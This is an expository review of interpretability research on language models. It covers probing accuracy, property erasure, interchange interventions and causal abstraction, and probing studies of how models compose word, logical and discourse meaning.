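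In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed them for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They kept only the 69,652 of the MultiNLI dataset's 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varies in these pairs, a network cannot use it to choose an answer.

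For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of the full dataset. They then probed both groups for tense, using sentences in both tenses, and repeated the procedure with datasets in which every subject or every object was singular. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probes had these accuracies, in percent:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
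|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Guessing would score 50%. The probes did almost as well when the property was useless as when it was useful, and in the other types of network, making the property useful never raised their scores by more than 2.6 percentage points. The probes could not have got these scores by memorising words, because the words that carry each property, such as the verbs in the tense task, did not appear in both their training and test sentences.

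The networks started with word vectors already trained on other text, and these supplied much of the information. When the same type of network started with random vectors, accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1% in the two groups, which remained close.

In an artificial version of the task, the sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and one string implied another if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, so it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. The probe became less accurate as the researchers shortened the networks' vectors from 600 numbers to 10, although the networks did the main task equally well at every length. Networks with longer vectors than they need may therefore be more likely to preserve irrelevant information.

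These results show that a probe's accuracy cannot establish whether a model uses tense. They don't suggest that language models ignore it, because predicting text does reward keeping track of tense. They also leave open how much the networks had learned to encode, because the probe's accuracy was compared with guessing rather than with its accuracy on an untrained network. Voita and Titov found that even layers with random weights preserve much of the information a probe needs.

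### Erasing a property

One way to find out whether a model needs a property is to remove it. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this called amnesic probing, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and rescale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Remove the component along w from every state h, which gives h′ = h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states. If it beats chance, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.
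4. Let the model continue from the altered states and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1). Then w · h = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08). A probe that uses only the direction w can no longer distinguish any two states, because w · h′ is always 0. The third step is necessary because a model may encode a property along several directions. The fifth step measures the damage from removing directions regardless of what they encode. If removing 40 directions for tense harms the predictions no more than removing 40 random ones, there is no sign that the model relied on tense.

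Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's predictions of missing words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor indicator of how much the predictions worsened when that property was removed.

Erasing a property can also remove other information while leaving some of the property behind. Suppose the first number in a noun's state is 2 for a helper and −2 for a recipient of help, and the second is 2 for a medical occupation and −2 for any other. If nurses always help and tourists always receive help in the training data, their states are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and a probe for the role will probably rely on both numbers equally. Removing the direction (1, 1) turns the nurse's state into (0, 0), which erases her occupation as well as her role. But a tourist who helps has the state (2, −2), which is at right angles to (1, 1), so erasure leaves it unchanged. If the predictions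 get worse, the researcher can't tell whether the model was using the role or the occupation. If they don't, the model may still be using the role in states that erasure didn't change.

Linear erasure also misses values that are encoded non-linearly. In the earlier example of grammatical agreement, no linear probe could tell matching pairs of numbers from mismatched ones, so the procedure would stop before removing anything, even though a later layer can still compare the two numbers.

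There are partial remedies. To check whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the later layers. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a formula that erases a property in one step. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if the states of every class have the same average, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. However, LEACE could not have separated role from occupation in the example above, because the two always occur together in the data. The researcher would need to add sentences in which tourists help.

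Ravichander and colleagues trained networks against a probe to suppress properties, but did not fully succeed. They point out that a model doesn't need a property if it does its task just as well without it, but that a drop in performance doesn't prove the property important. Even a clean erasure can show only that the model needed what was erased. An account of how a model builds meanings also predicts what the model would output if an intermediate value were different.

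### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention tests this prediction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source. In the base run, she replaces the state that supposedly holds an intermediate value with the corresponding state from the source run, lets the model finish, and compares its output with the one the account predicts.

Suppose the base is "2 × (3 + 4)" and the source is "5 × (1 + 2)". On the account that the model evaluates the bracket first, a state soon after the bracket should hold 7 in the base run and 3 in the source run. Copying it should make the model answer 2 × 3 = 6, which is not the answer to either problem. Other accounts of what the state holds predict other answers:

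| What the state holds | In the base run | In the source run | Predicted answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the bracket | 7 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The first product, if the model multiplies out | 6 | 5 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| The final answer | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that the model uses | – | – | 14 |

The swap gives a different result in each of the four cases, but a probe might decode 7 from the base run's state in all of them, because the model may preserve information it doesn't use.

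Copying a whole state replaces everything in it, including information unrelated to the account. Researchers therefore often copy only the component along certain directions. For a single direction w of length 1, the new state is

h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base)w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) again, a base state of (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along w, and a source state of (1, 5) has a component of 4.6. The swap adds the difference of 2 along w, so the new state is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). This sets the component to a value that a real input produced, whereas erasure would have set it to 0.

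### Causal abstraction

An account with several variables makes many such predictions. If all of them hold, the algorithm that the account describes is a causal abstraction of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* states the condition, in slightly different notation, as

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)).

N is the network and A the algorithm. Nᵢ is the network under an intervention i, and A_ω(i) is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention ω(i). Run gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating must therefore give the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm. The equation for compositionality has a similar form, with syntactic rules in place of interventions.

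Researchers cannot try every intervention, so they sample pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They also seldom know in advance which directions hold a variable, so a common method, distributed alignment search, learns them. It rotates the states, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates the result back, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. A high accuracy may therefore result partly from this training and not only from how the network computes its answers.

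### Two-step tasks with and without a middle step

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) combined decoding with interventions to test whether models take the middle step in 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one task, f turns an English word into its antonym and g translates the antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In others, the model has to go from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth, from a landmark to its country and then to the capital, or from a number x to x + 100 and then to twice that. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new x. It usually didn't describe the task, because wording such as "the birth year of the director" might have encouraged the model to take the steps one at a time.

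Models often failed to combine steps that they could take separately. On examples where Llama 3 3B got each step right separately, it got the combination wrong 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. In a comparison on four tasks, this failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers.

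Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle step in examples that Llama 3 3B had answered correctly. They applied the model's final output step to its earlier states, as Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did for arithmetic. They scored each value by dividing 1 by its rank among all tokens, so a value scores 1 if it ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. Twelve of the tasks had enough correct examples to analyse.

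In the Spanish antonym task, the scores peaked first for x, then for f(x), then for g(f(x)). In the task with directors, f(x) was not detectable before the model produced the year. Even the similar arithmetic tasks x + 10 and x + 100 showed different patterns. In 82% of individual examples, intermediate values were either clearly detectable or clearly not, with a highest score of at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The model's success rate on a task was only weakly related to how detectable the middle step was (r² = 0.22), and in several tasks the middle step was also detectable when the final answer was wrong.

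Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked at which tasks lacked a middle step. For each task, they searched for a single vector that, when added to the embedding of x, came close to the vector the model uses to output g(f(x)). The better such a vector worked, the less detectable the intermediate values were (r² = 0.65 across the tasks, and 0.66 on average over five models). A model may therefore treat a combination it learned well in training as one function. This would differ from Evans's list of 100 sentences because the same vector works for every x.

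#### Copying the middle step

A high score for f(x) does not show that the model uses it. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore copied states between tasks that share a first step but differ in the second. For example, the base run might turn "bogus" into the Spanish for its antonym, while the source run turns "philosophical" into "praktisch", the German for "practical". If the copied state holds "practical" and the model uses it, the base run should now favour the Spanish "práctico". For base runs with a detectable middle step, the average effects in the antonym tasks were:

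| Answer | In the example | Change in its score |
|---|---|---|
| The base run's own answer | auténtico | −0.95 |
| The base run's antonym in the source run's language | authentisch | −0.40 |
| The source run's antonym in the base run's language | práctico | +0.20 |
| The source run's own answer | praktisch | +0.24 |

The two-step account predicts the rise for "práctico". If the model mapped "philosophical" straight to a German word, there would be no reason to expect this rise. But the source run's own answer rose slightly more, so the copied state probably also carried that answer or the requirement to translate into German. The largest effect was the loss of the original answer, which a disruptive change could also cause.

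Khandelwal and Pavlick copied the same kind of state into base runs that had no detectable middle step. They tested two tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive. The effects were weaker in these runs than in runs with a detectable middle step, and both were smaller than for antonyms. When they copied states from the x + 10 arithmetic task into the x + 100 task, the main effect was to replace the base run's answer with the source run's, as if the state held the finished result.

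For the antonym examples with a detectable middle step, this is evidence against the model going directly from the word to the translation, and against it representing the antonym without using it. The evidence against a middle step in the director task is weaker, because it depends on a failed attempt to decode one. The decoding method looks only for the first token of each value, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese, and only in the format that the model uses for output, so it could miss a director identified in another format. A second decoding method gave similar results overall, but it also searched for tokens.

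Copying had weaker effects in runs without a detectable middle step, which is consistent with the model computing the answer directly in those runs. The effects would also be weaker if those runs used another format for the middle step, or used it at a layer other than layer 18, which received the copied states. The study's clearest evidence is against any account that treats all the tasks alike, because Llama 3 3B passes through f(x) in this format in at least some antonym runs but fails to do so in at least some director runs.

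### States outside the normal range and spurious routes

An intervention can create a state that no input would produce. In the example with nurses and tourists, the number for the role is always 2 or −2, but erasure can set it to 0. Swapping in a component from another input gives that component a value that does occur, but the combination may still be one that no input would produce. For example, copying only the grammatical number of "dogs" into the state for "dog" may create a singular noun with plural marking. The later layers never encountered such a state in training, so the output may change because the state is unusual rather than because the model uses the value. The same doubt arose when Aljaafari and colleagues merged the tokens of a phrase.

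Researchers can check whether an altered state is further from the original than the states of ordinary inputs are from one another. Muratore and Mathis (2026) use linear swaps in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* partly because these swaps allow such comparisons of size.

A swap can also produce the predicted output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They then give its states an extra number that records the subject's gender but that no later layer uses. Suppose this number is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A second number controls the verb. It is −1 for singular subjects, and any positive value leads to "are". "The man next to the counter" has the state (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter"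 has (3, −1), so the model continues both with "is".

A researcher now tests the false hypothesis that a man requires "is" and a woman requires "are". She swaps the component along the direction halfway between the axes of the two numbers. Copying it from the woman's state to the man's adds (3, 3) to his state, which becomes (0, 2), so the model continues with "are". Copying it the other way changes the woman's state to (0, −4), so the model continues with "is". Both results match the hypothesis even though the model never uses gender, because the swap turns a difference in the idle number into a change in the number that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

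The model's behaviour without intervention would reveal this mistake, because it continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A false account is harder to detect when it gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. In the bracket problem, one part of a state might hold a 7 that the model doesn't use, while another part controls the answer. A search for the best directions could then combine the two parts and make the 7 appear to affect the answer. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

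Makelov and colleagues raised an earlier form of the problem in 2024. It involves a dormant direction, which is inactive on ordinary inputs but changes the output if an intervention activates it. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may legitimately use directions that a network normally ignores. Parasite features can arise without a dormant direction, since the number that controls the verb is active in every sentence. Checking whether the altered states look normal may therefore not reveal them. In the toy model, changing the gender number alone would reveal them, because the verb would stay the same. In a real model, the researcher first has to work out which parts the search has joined.

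### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The result of an intervention also depends on how the researcher translates states into variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a yes-or-no task on four inputs that are each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if the first two inputs match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another computes only the result for the first pair, L, and gets the final answer, D, directly from all four inputs.

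A change of variables turns the second algorithm into the first. The researcher defines R as 1 if L and D are equal and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, L is 1 and D is 0, so R is 0, correctly indicating that the last two inputs differ. This definition gives the correct value of R for every input, although the second algorithm never compares the last two inputs as a separate step. To change L while keeping R fixed, the researcher has to change L and D together. The system's status as an implementation of the first algorithm depends on whether this counts as one intervention or two.

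*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted mapping can fit almost any algorithm to any network, assuming that the network solves the task, that each input produces its own state in every layer, and that some state in each layer leads to each possible output. Under these assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can identify which two inputs the swapped parts came from and return a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then computes the answer, and the network only has to output it.

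The paper's experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With a complex non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy was already nearly perfect at the start of training, when the weights were random. With a linear mapping, it approached that level only in the fully trained model.

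The non-linear mappings worked on new test sentences, so they had not just memorised individual examples. But they failed when the training and test sentences shared no names. Researchers should therefore test a mapping on names and combinations absent from its training data, as they would a probe.

The most common reply is to restrict the mapping to linear functions, and Muratore and Mathis do so for this reason. This rules out the definition of R above, because no straight line separates the cases in which L and D are equal from the others. But the model may encode some values non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also found that even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the mapping may have learned part of the task. Parasite features are another reason not to treat linearity as sufficient.

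### Several explanations of one small network

Even strict tests on tiny networks can leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways, for example by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, or by checking whether only the first is true and whether only the second is.

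The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every set of units as a possible location for an algorithm's variables. They tested two candidate algorithms, and each reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% at several locations. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting the units in those parts as logical operations. They found many parts that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single part.

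Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at two locations as two conflicting explanations, but a network could do the same computation twice. It could also run two algorithms side by side. The explanations are harder to reconcile when two algorithms assign different variables to the same units, as with different interpretations of one part. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a given network can map to a given algorithm in more than one way.

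Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. If an explanation only has to predict or control the network's behaviour, several may be acceptable. If it has to reveal the one algorithm that the network uses, researchers need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence. A compositional account that claims to describe how a model arrives at a meaning needs those stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence, because rival accounts may predict the same outputs.

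### Finding the inputs on which an account holds

A middling accuracy is hard to interpret because an account may be slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swapping states between them, in both directions, gives the outputs the account predicts. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

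Their first example is a GPT-2 model that learned to compute

(p and q) or r,

where p, q and r are simple facts about the input, each true half of the time. The model gave the right answer for 99.7% of test inputs. It learned from inputs and answers alone, so it could equally have computed (p or r) and (q or r), which always has the same value.

Li, Tan and colleagues began with the crude hypothesis that a state in layer 7 held the final answer. About 78% of the swaps were consistent with it. However, "p and q" was false for most inputs in the main group of linked inputs. The answer for these inputs is r, so a state that held only r would look as if it held the answer.

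A short calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the state holds only r. If "p and q" is false in both inputs, the swap always gives the predicted answer, and if it is true in both, the answer is true whatever r is. A swap can therefore fail only if "p and q" is true in one input and false in the other, which has probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8. Half of these swaps fail, those where r is false in the source. The expected accuracy is then 1 − 3/16, or about 81%, close to the observed 78%.

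The researchers then made the failed hypothesis more detailed by adding "p and q" as a separate variable. They found a state that matched this variable almost perfectly, and applied the method again to an earlier state to find p.

The method could help with compositional accounts that hold only for some expressions, as the two-step account seemed to hold for antonyms but not directors. But a researcher who removes the inputs on which her account fails will get a high accuracy whatever the model does. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to from its properties. If the classifier works on new inputs, the boundary between the groups is at least regular, and the researcher can state in advance which inputs the account covers.

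### Rivals that survive every swap

In the bracket problem, an answer of 13 or 14 after the swap counts against the account on which the model evaluates the bracket first. An answer of 6 fits several accounts. The model may have added 1 and 2, or it may have remembered their sum. The copied state could also hold 1 and 2 separately for a later layer to add, which would still give 2 × 3 = 6. To test this last possibility, the researcher could look for a component that is the same for 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 and swap only that component. If the model still answers 6, the account with two separate numbers needs a further assumption, such as a parasite feature, to explain the result.

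Muratore and Mathis point out that interchange intervention accuracy ignores the algorithm's inner workings. It only compares the algorithm's output after an intervention with the network's. Two algorithms that give the same outputs after every tested intervention therefore get the same score, even if they compute a value differently or differ in variables that nobody changed. Intervening on those variables too can distinguish the algorithms, but some theories would agree on every possible intervention, such as the theory that "John" refers to John and the theory that it refers to the set containing only John.

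A researcher can make the problem manageable by fixing a list of algorithms, a family of mappings and a set of inputs before the experiment. If the algorithms predict different outputs, swaps may eliminate all but one. The remaining algorithm then fits the results better than the others on the list, under the researcher's assumptions about format, but an algorithm left off the list may have predicted the same results.

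## What probing studies have and have not excluded

Most probing studies look for one property at a time, so judging a whole theory of sentence meaning requires combining many of them. Marro did this for a theory from formal semantics. He searched Google Scholar for papers containing "probing classifier", "transformer" and "semantic", then discarded purely theoretical papers and filtered the rest by model type and publication quality, among other criteria. This left 21 studies as of spring 2025.

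### Four levels of meaning

Marro assigned each property that these studies probed to one of four levels. At the level of words, the basic units are concepts. The syntax-semantics interface covers how words fit together in a clause, so its units include predicates, their arguments and semantic roles such as helper and helped. Propositions have truth values and combine through logical operations. Discourse includes what speakers imply and which information is new to the listener.

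He called a result good if the F1 score was above 90 and no study disagreed, and moderate if it was between 70 and 90 with some disagreement. Fair results were below 70 and conflicting, and poor ones were below 60. His main findings were:

| Level | Good | Moderate | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Types of entity | Relations between words | – | – |
| Syntax-semantics interface | Phrases, semantic roles, properties of predicates | Tense and inflection | Grammatical functions, coreference, properties of predicates | Events, negation |
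| Propositions | – | – | Logical operators | Monotonicity, spotting an out-of-place word |
| Discourse | – | Figures of speech, informational status | Speech acts, organisation of a discourse | Large-scale structure |

Probing scores tend to fall as the units get larger. Marro notes that it is especially hard to detect how one word changes the logic of a whole proposition. For some discourse properties, joining word vectors that ignore context worked at least as well as a transformer. Marro interprets this pattern to mean either that the models lack compositional competence as his framework defines it, or that they produce similar behaviour without symbolic computation.

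Both readings assume that the scores are comparable, which is doubtful. A probe that scores 65% on a task with three equally common answers has covered 32 of the 67 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 48%. A probe that scores 72% on a task with two equally common answers has covered 22 of 50, or 44%. The first result is slightly better, but a scale based on raw scores ranks it lower.

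Some high scores may also have little to do with training. For grammatical relations, even the random layer in Voita and Titov's experiment gave an accuracy above 90%. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but passing a threshold of 90 does not guarantee that the model learned to combine words.

Results also depend on the type of probe. Properties of predicates appear in the table twice because the results for them were good in a study by Tenney and colleagues and fair in one by Chen and Gao, who used a different probing method.

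The low scores rest on little evidence. Marro lists nine studies on the syntax-semantics interface but only five on propositions. The poor results for monotonicity and large-scale discourse structure each come from a single study. Of the 20 studies in his table, 19 appeared in 2023 or earlier, so the pattern mostly describes older models.

### Words and phrases

Good scores on entity types are weak evidence of composition, because a single word is often enough to tell whether an entity is a person or a place. Adjectives are more informative, since phrases of the same form can support different inferences. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the answers of 12 models with what could be read from their internal states. The LLaMA 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families each supplied a small base model, its instruction-tuned version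 and a larger model.

They used three tasks:

- In AddOne, the model has to decide whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested.
- In PLANE, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. A theory on which every adjective intersects with its noun gets the elephant wrong.
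- In CompComb, a set of 45 triples, the model has to judge that "coat" is closer in meaning to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat".

The models' answers varied greatly. On AddOne, instruction tuning reduced LLaMA 2 7B's F1 score from 78.0 to 18.0 but CodeLlama 7B's only from 78.5 to 75.4. The larger Qwen model scored 12.6 and the smaller one 77.6. Linear probes for the correct answers to AddOne and PLANE nevertheless beat a random baseline across models and layers, usually doing best in the middle layers. For CompComb, the similarities between the words' vectors also gave above-chance results. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but that their answers do not always reflect it.

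Some of the bad answers may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models gave the same answer every time. On PLANE, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model gets on a balanced test with two possible answers if it always gives the same one. F1 is then 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other, for an average of 1/3. If this is what happened, the prompts failed to elicit any judgement about the phrases, and these scores are poor evidence about how the models understand adjectives.

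The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, of which PLANE provides 60,012 for training. A probe could learn from these that "red" carries over from cars to vehicles and "small" does not carry over from elephants to animals, even if the model had not combined either adjective with its noun. A combination split could detect this shortcut, but a random baseline can't.

Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use what the probes found. Their results suggest that a linear probe can learn these inferences from the models' internal states, but they don't exclude any particular way of combining an adjective with a noun.

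### Semantic roles

The good scores for semantic roles in Marro's review are evidence against the view that a model registers only which words occur in a sentence. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the sentences and baselines rule out shortcuts, such as relying on the nouns' usual roles or on word order, which even random layers preserve.

A model may also encode the roles without their having much effect on its vector for the whole sentence. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) had people rate how similar in meaning the two sentences were in each of 2,800 pairs, built from systematically varied combinations of words. Similarities between the sentence vectors of the transformers they tested matched these ratings poorly. Simple hybrid models, which combined word vectors with an explicit analysis of sentence structure, matched the ratings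 considerably better because, like people, they were sensitive to specific changes in structure.

This result, like Yu and Ettinger's results for phrases such as "law school" and "school law", is evidence against any account in which the distance between two sentence vectors measures how much the sentences differ in compositional meaning. A model that fails this test could still encode who helped whom in a few directions that contribute little to the overall distance.

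### "And", "or" and truth values

Logical connectives are among the simplest operations on propositions. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) tested whether small models can learn the difference between "and" and "or" from text alone. They trained transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with between 192,000 and 545,000 parameters on formulas of propositional logic. The language had five interchangeable symbols for "and", five for "or" and five for "not", so a model that had learned their meanings should have given symbols with the same meaning similar vectors.

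The probe took one symbol each for "not", "and" and "or" as examples, then matched each of the other 12 symbols to the example with the most similar vector. Guessing would get a third of them right. "Not" is easy to recognise from grammar, because it applies to one formula while "and" and "or" each join two. A model that recognises "not" but confuses "and" with "or" should get all 4 "not" symbols and half of the other 8 right, for a score of 8 out of 12, or 67%.

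What a model could learn depended on its training text. Traylor and colleagues allowed any grammatical formula in one corpus. "And" and "or" occur in the same positions there, so their positions provide no evidence about which is which. In another corpus, they left out formulas that cannot be true. This helps distinguish the two words, because "p and not p" never occurs but "p or not p" can. The most informative corpus also stated which variables were true.

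Only a small transformer trained on the most informative corpus separated "and" from "or" perfectly. The other models separated them partly or not at all, although nearly all of them separated "not". For these models, the results are evidence against the view that each connective has its own meaning in the embedding layer. Traylor and colleagues stress that a higher layer could still make the distinction.

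#### A probe that missed the answer

Two years later, larger models trained on far more data did much better. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues generated 819 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". They used these to train two transformers with about 87 million parameters each. One predicted the next symbol, like GPT-2, and the other filled in missing symbols, like RoBERTa. No equation in the training data had just "true" or "false" on one side.

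A probe then received the models' vectors for two new formulas and had to decide whether they had the same truth value. Its accuracy was 98.8% for the GPT-2-style model and 49.9% for an untrained copy. Memorized sentences cannot explain this result, since the formulas are nested and the test sentences were new. However, the result depended on how the training equations used the equals sign. When Wu and colleagues removed reversed equations and equations between a formula and itself, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

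The same kind of probe scored only 50.1% on the model like RoBERTa. But Wu and colleagues also tested this model without a probe, by having it fill in "true" or "false" in an equation, and it was right 95.4% of the time. The model could therefore compute the truth values, and it would have been a mistake to exclude this ability based on the probe's score alone. The probe averaged over all positions, which may have obscured the value. A probe that weighted positions differently scored 63.8%, and extra linear layers raised this to as much as 83.4%.

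#### Truth in ordinary sentences

For ordinary language, researchers can look for a direction in a model's internal states that separates true sentences from false ones. If the model computes truth values, the same direction should also separate true from false sentences that contain negation or conjunction.

A probe may fail on negated sentences because the model's state doesn't record whether they are true, or because the probe also relies on something that matched truth in its training data. Suppose the first number in a state is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 if the words usually go together and −1 if they don't. "Paris is in France" then has the state (1, 1), and "Paris is in Spain" has (−1, −1). A probe trained only on such sentences may learn to add the two numbers. "Paris is not in France" has (−1, 1), and "Paris is not in Spain" has (1, −1), so the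 sum is 0 for both and the probe can't tell them apart, even though the first number records which one is true.

Without the first number, the probe would instead classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Training on affirmative and negated sentences together distinguishes the two explanations. If the state records truth, a linear probe can learn to use that number alone, but if it records only the association between the words and, separately, whether the sentence contains "not", the probe must fail for the same reason as in the grammatical agreement example.

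Conjunctions require a different check. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false, but it becomes true if "or" replaces "and". A direction that tracks how many clauses are true gives both sentences the same value, so a test needs many such pairs with exactly one true clause. Wu and colleagues' logic model had to handle such cases, because the truth of a nested formula depends on which connectives join its parts. Its success is evidence that training on text can produce truth values for complex expressions, but only in an artificial language with suitable data.

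### Monotonicity

"Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies". Negation reverses the direction, so "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Linguists call the first kind of context upward monotone and the second downward monotone. Negative polarity items (NPIs), such as "any" and "ever", are mostly restricted to downward monotone contexts. We can say "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies".

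Marro's review of transformers puts monotonicity in the lowest band. By contrast, *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) found it easy to decode from LSTMs, which the review did not cover. The researchers probed the internal state just before an NPI would appear. They used a linear probe because the models' output layer is linear, the same reason as for the arithmetic networks.

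The probe's accuracy was 97% on a balanced mixture of nine types of context, including negation, questions and conditionals. To test whether these types share a category, Jumelet and colleagues trained further probes on eight types each and tested each probe on the ninth. Accuracy was 91–97% for five types, 78–81% for three, and 66% for superlatives. Nine unrelated representations would not explain these results. The lower scores suggest the category does not cover every type equally well.

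The probe might have detected only that an NPI could come next, so Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing one of 40 NPIs from the training text and trained new models. Accuracy on the mixture of contexts was still 95%, so the models had learned to group these contexts without being trained on words like "any".

To see whether the original models used the same information as the probe when predicting NPIs, Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe's weights with the weights the models use to predict each of 50,000 words. When they ranked the words by similarity to the probe, 11 NPIs had a median rank of 9. They also trained models on text without NPIs in one type of downward context, such as after "rarely". These models still tended to give NPIs a higher probability in that context than in a matching upward one, though less reliably than the original models did.

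This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot form a shared category of downward monotone contexts, but weaker evidence that they understand the inferences. Jumelet and colleagues ask whether the models know which conclusions follow or rely on something else the contexts have in common. A test of the inferences would have to compare sentences about a general category, such as cookies, with sentences about a narrower one, such as chocolate cookies.

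### Belief and desire

Reports of belief and desire provide counterexamples to simple theories of compositional meaning. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin but not want to meet the first person in space, because she doesn't know they are the same person. But replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" in "He speaks Lao" doesn't change whether the sentence is true. To interpret these sentences correctly, a model has to treat this kind of substitution differently after "wants to meet" than after "speaks".

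Wu and colleagues probed GPT-2 XL and BERT-large, the largest models in their families, for this difference. The probe received vectors for two sentences that differed only in such a substitution, and predicted whether the sentences were equivalent. It got every simple pair right, but a probe can do this just by detecting a verb like "wants". The researchers therefore joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every sentence now contained both kinds of verb, and the answer depended on which clause had changed.

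Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a separate test on simple sentences, Wu and colleagues found that the original vectors were not significantly more similar in one kind of pair than in the other. They conclude that the models do not adequately represent the phenomenon.

The experiment with formulas can serve as a rough positive control. The probe failed on the model like RoBERTa even though that model could compute the truth values. BERT is a similar model, so the probe's failure on BERT is weak evidence that BERT lacks the distinction. The failure on GPT-2 XL is somewhat stronger evidence, because the same kind of probe succeeded on a model of that type, though with artificial formulas rather than English.

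The linking assumption is also strong, because a model can understand "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" without computing whether it is equivalent to another sentence. The probe had to infer that relation from two vectors that the model had produced separately. A more direct test would probe a single sentence for an intermediate value, such as whether "Yuri Gagarin" stands in a context that depends on what someone believes. The 2023 results therefore do not settle whether the models tested distinguish such contexts, and they provide no evidence about newer models.

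### Facts and entities in a discourse

To follow a discourse, a model has to keep facts apart as well as determine whether they are true. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed propositional probes, which assemble facts from separately decoded parts. For example, one probe might detect mentions of a nurse and a chief executive, and another might detect mentions of Singapore and Canada. A further step is then needed to work out who lives where.

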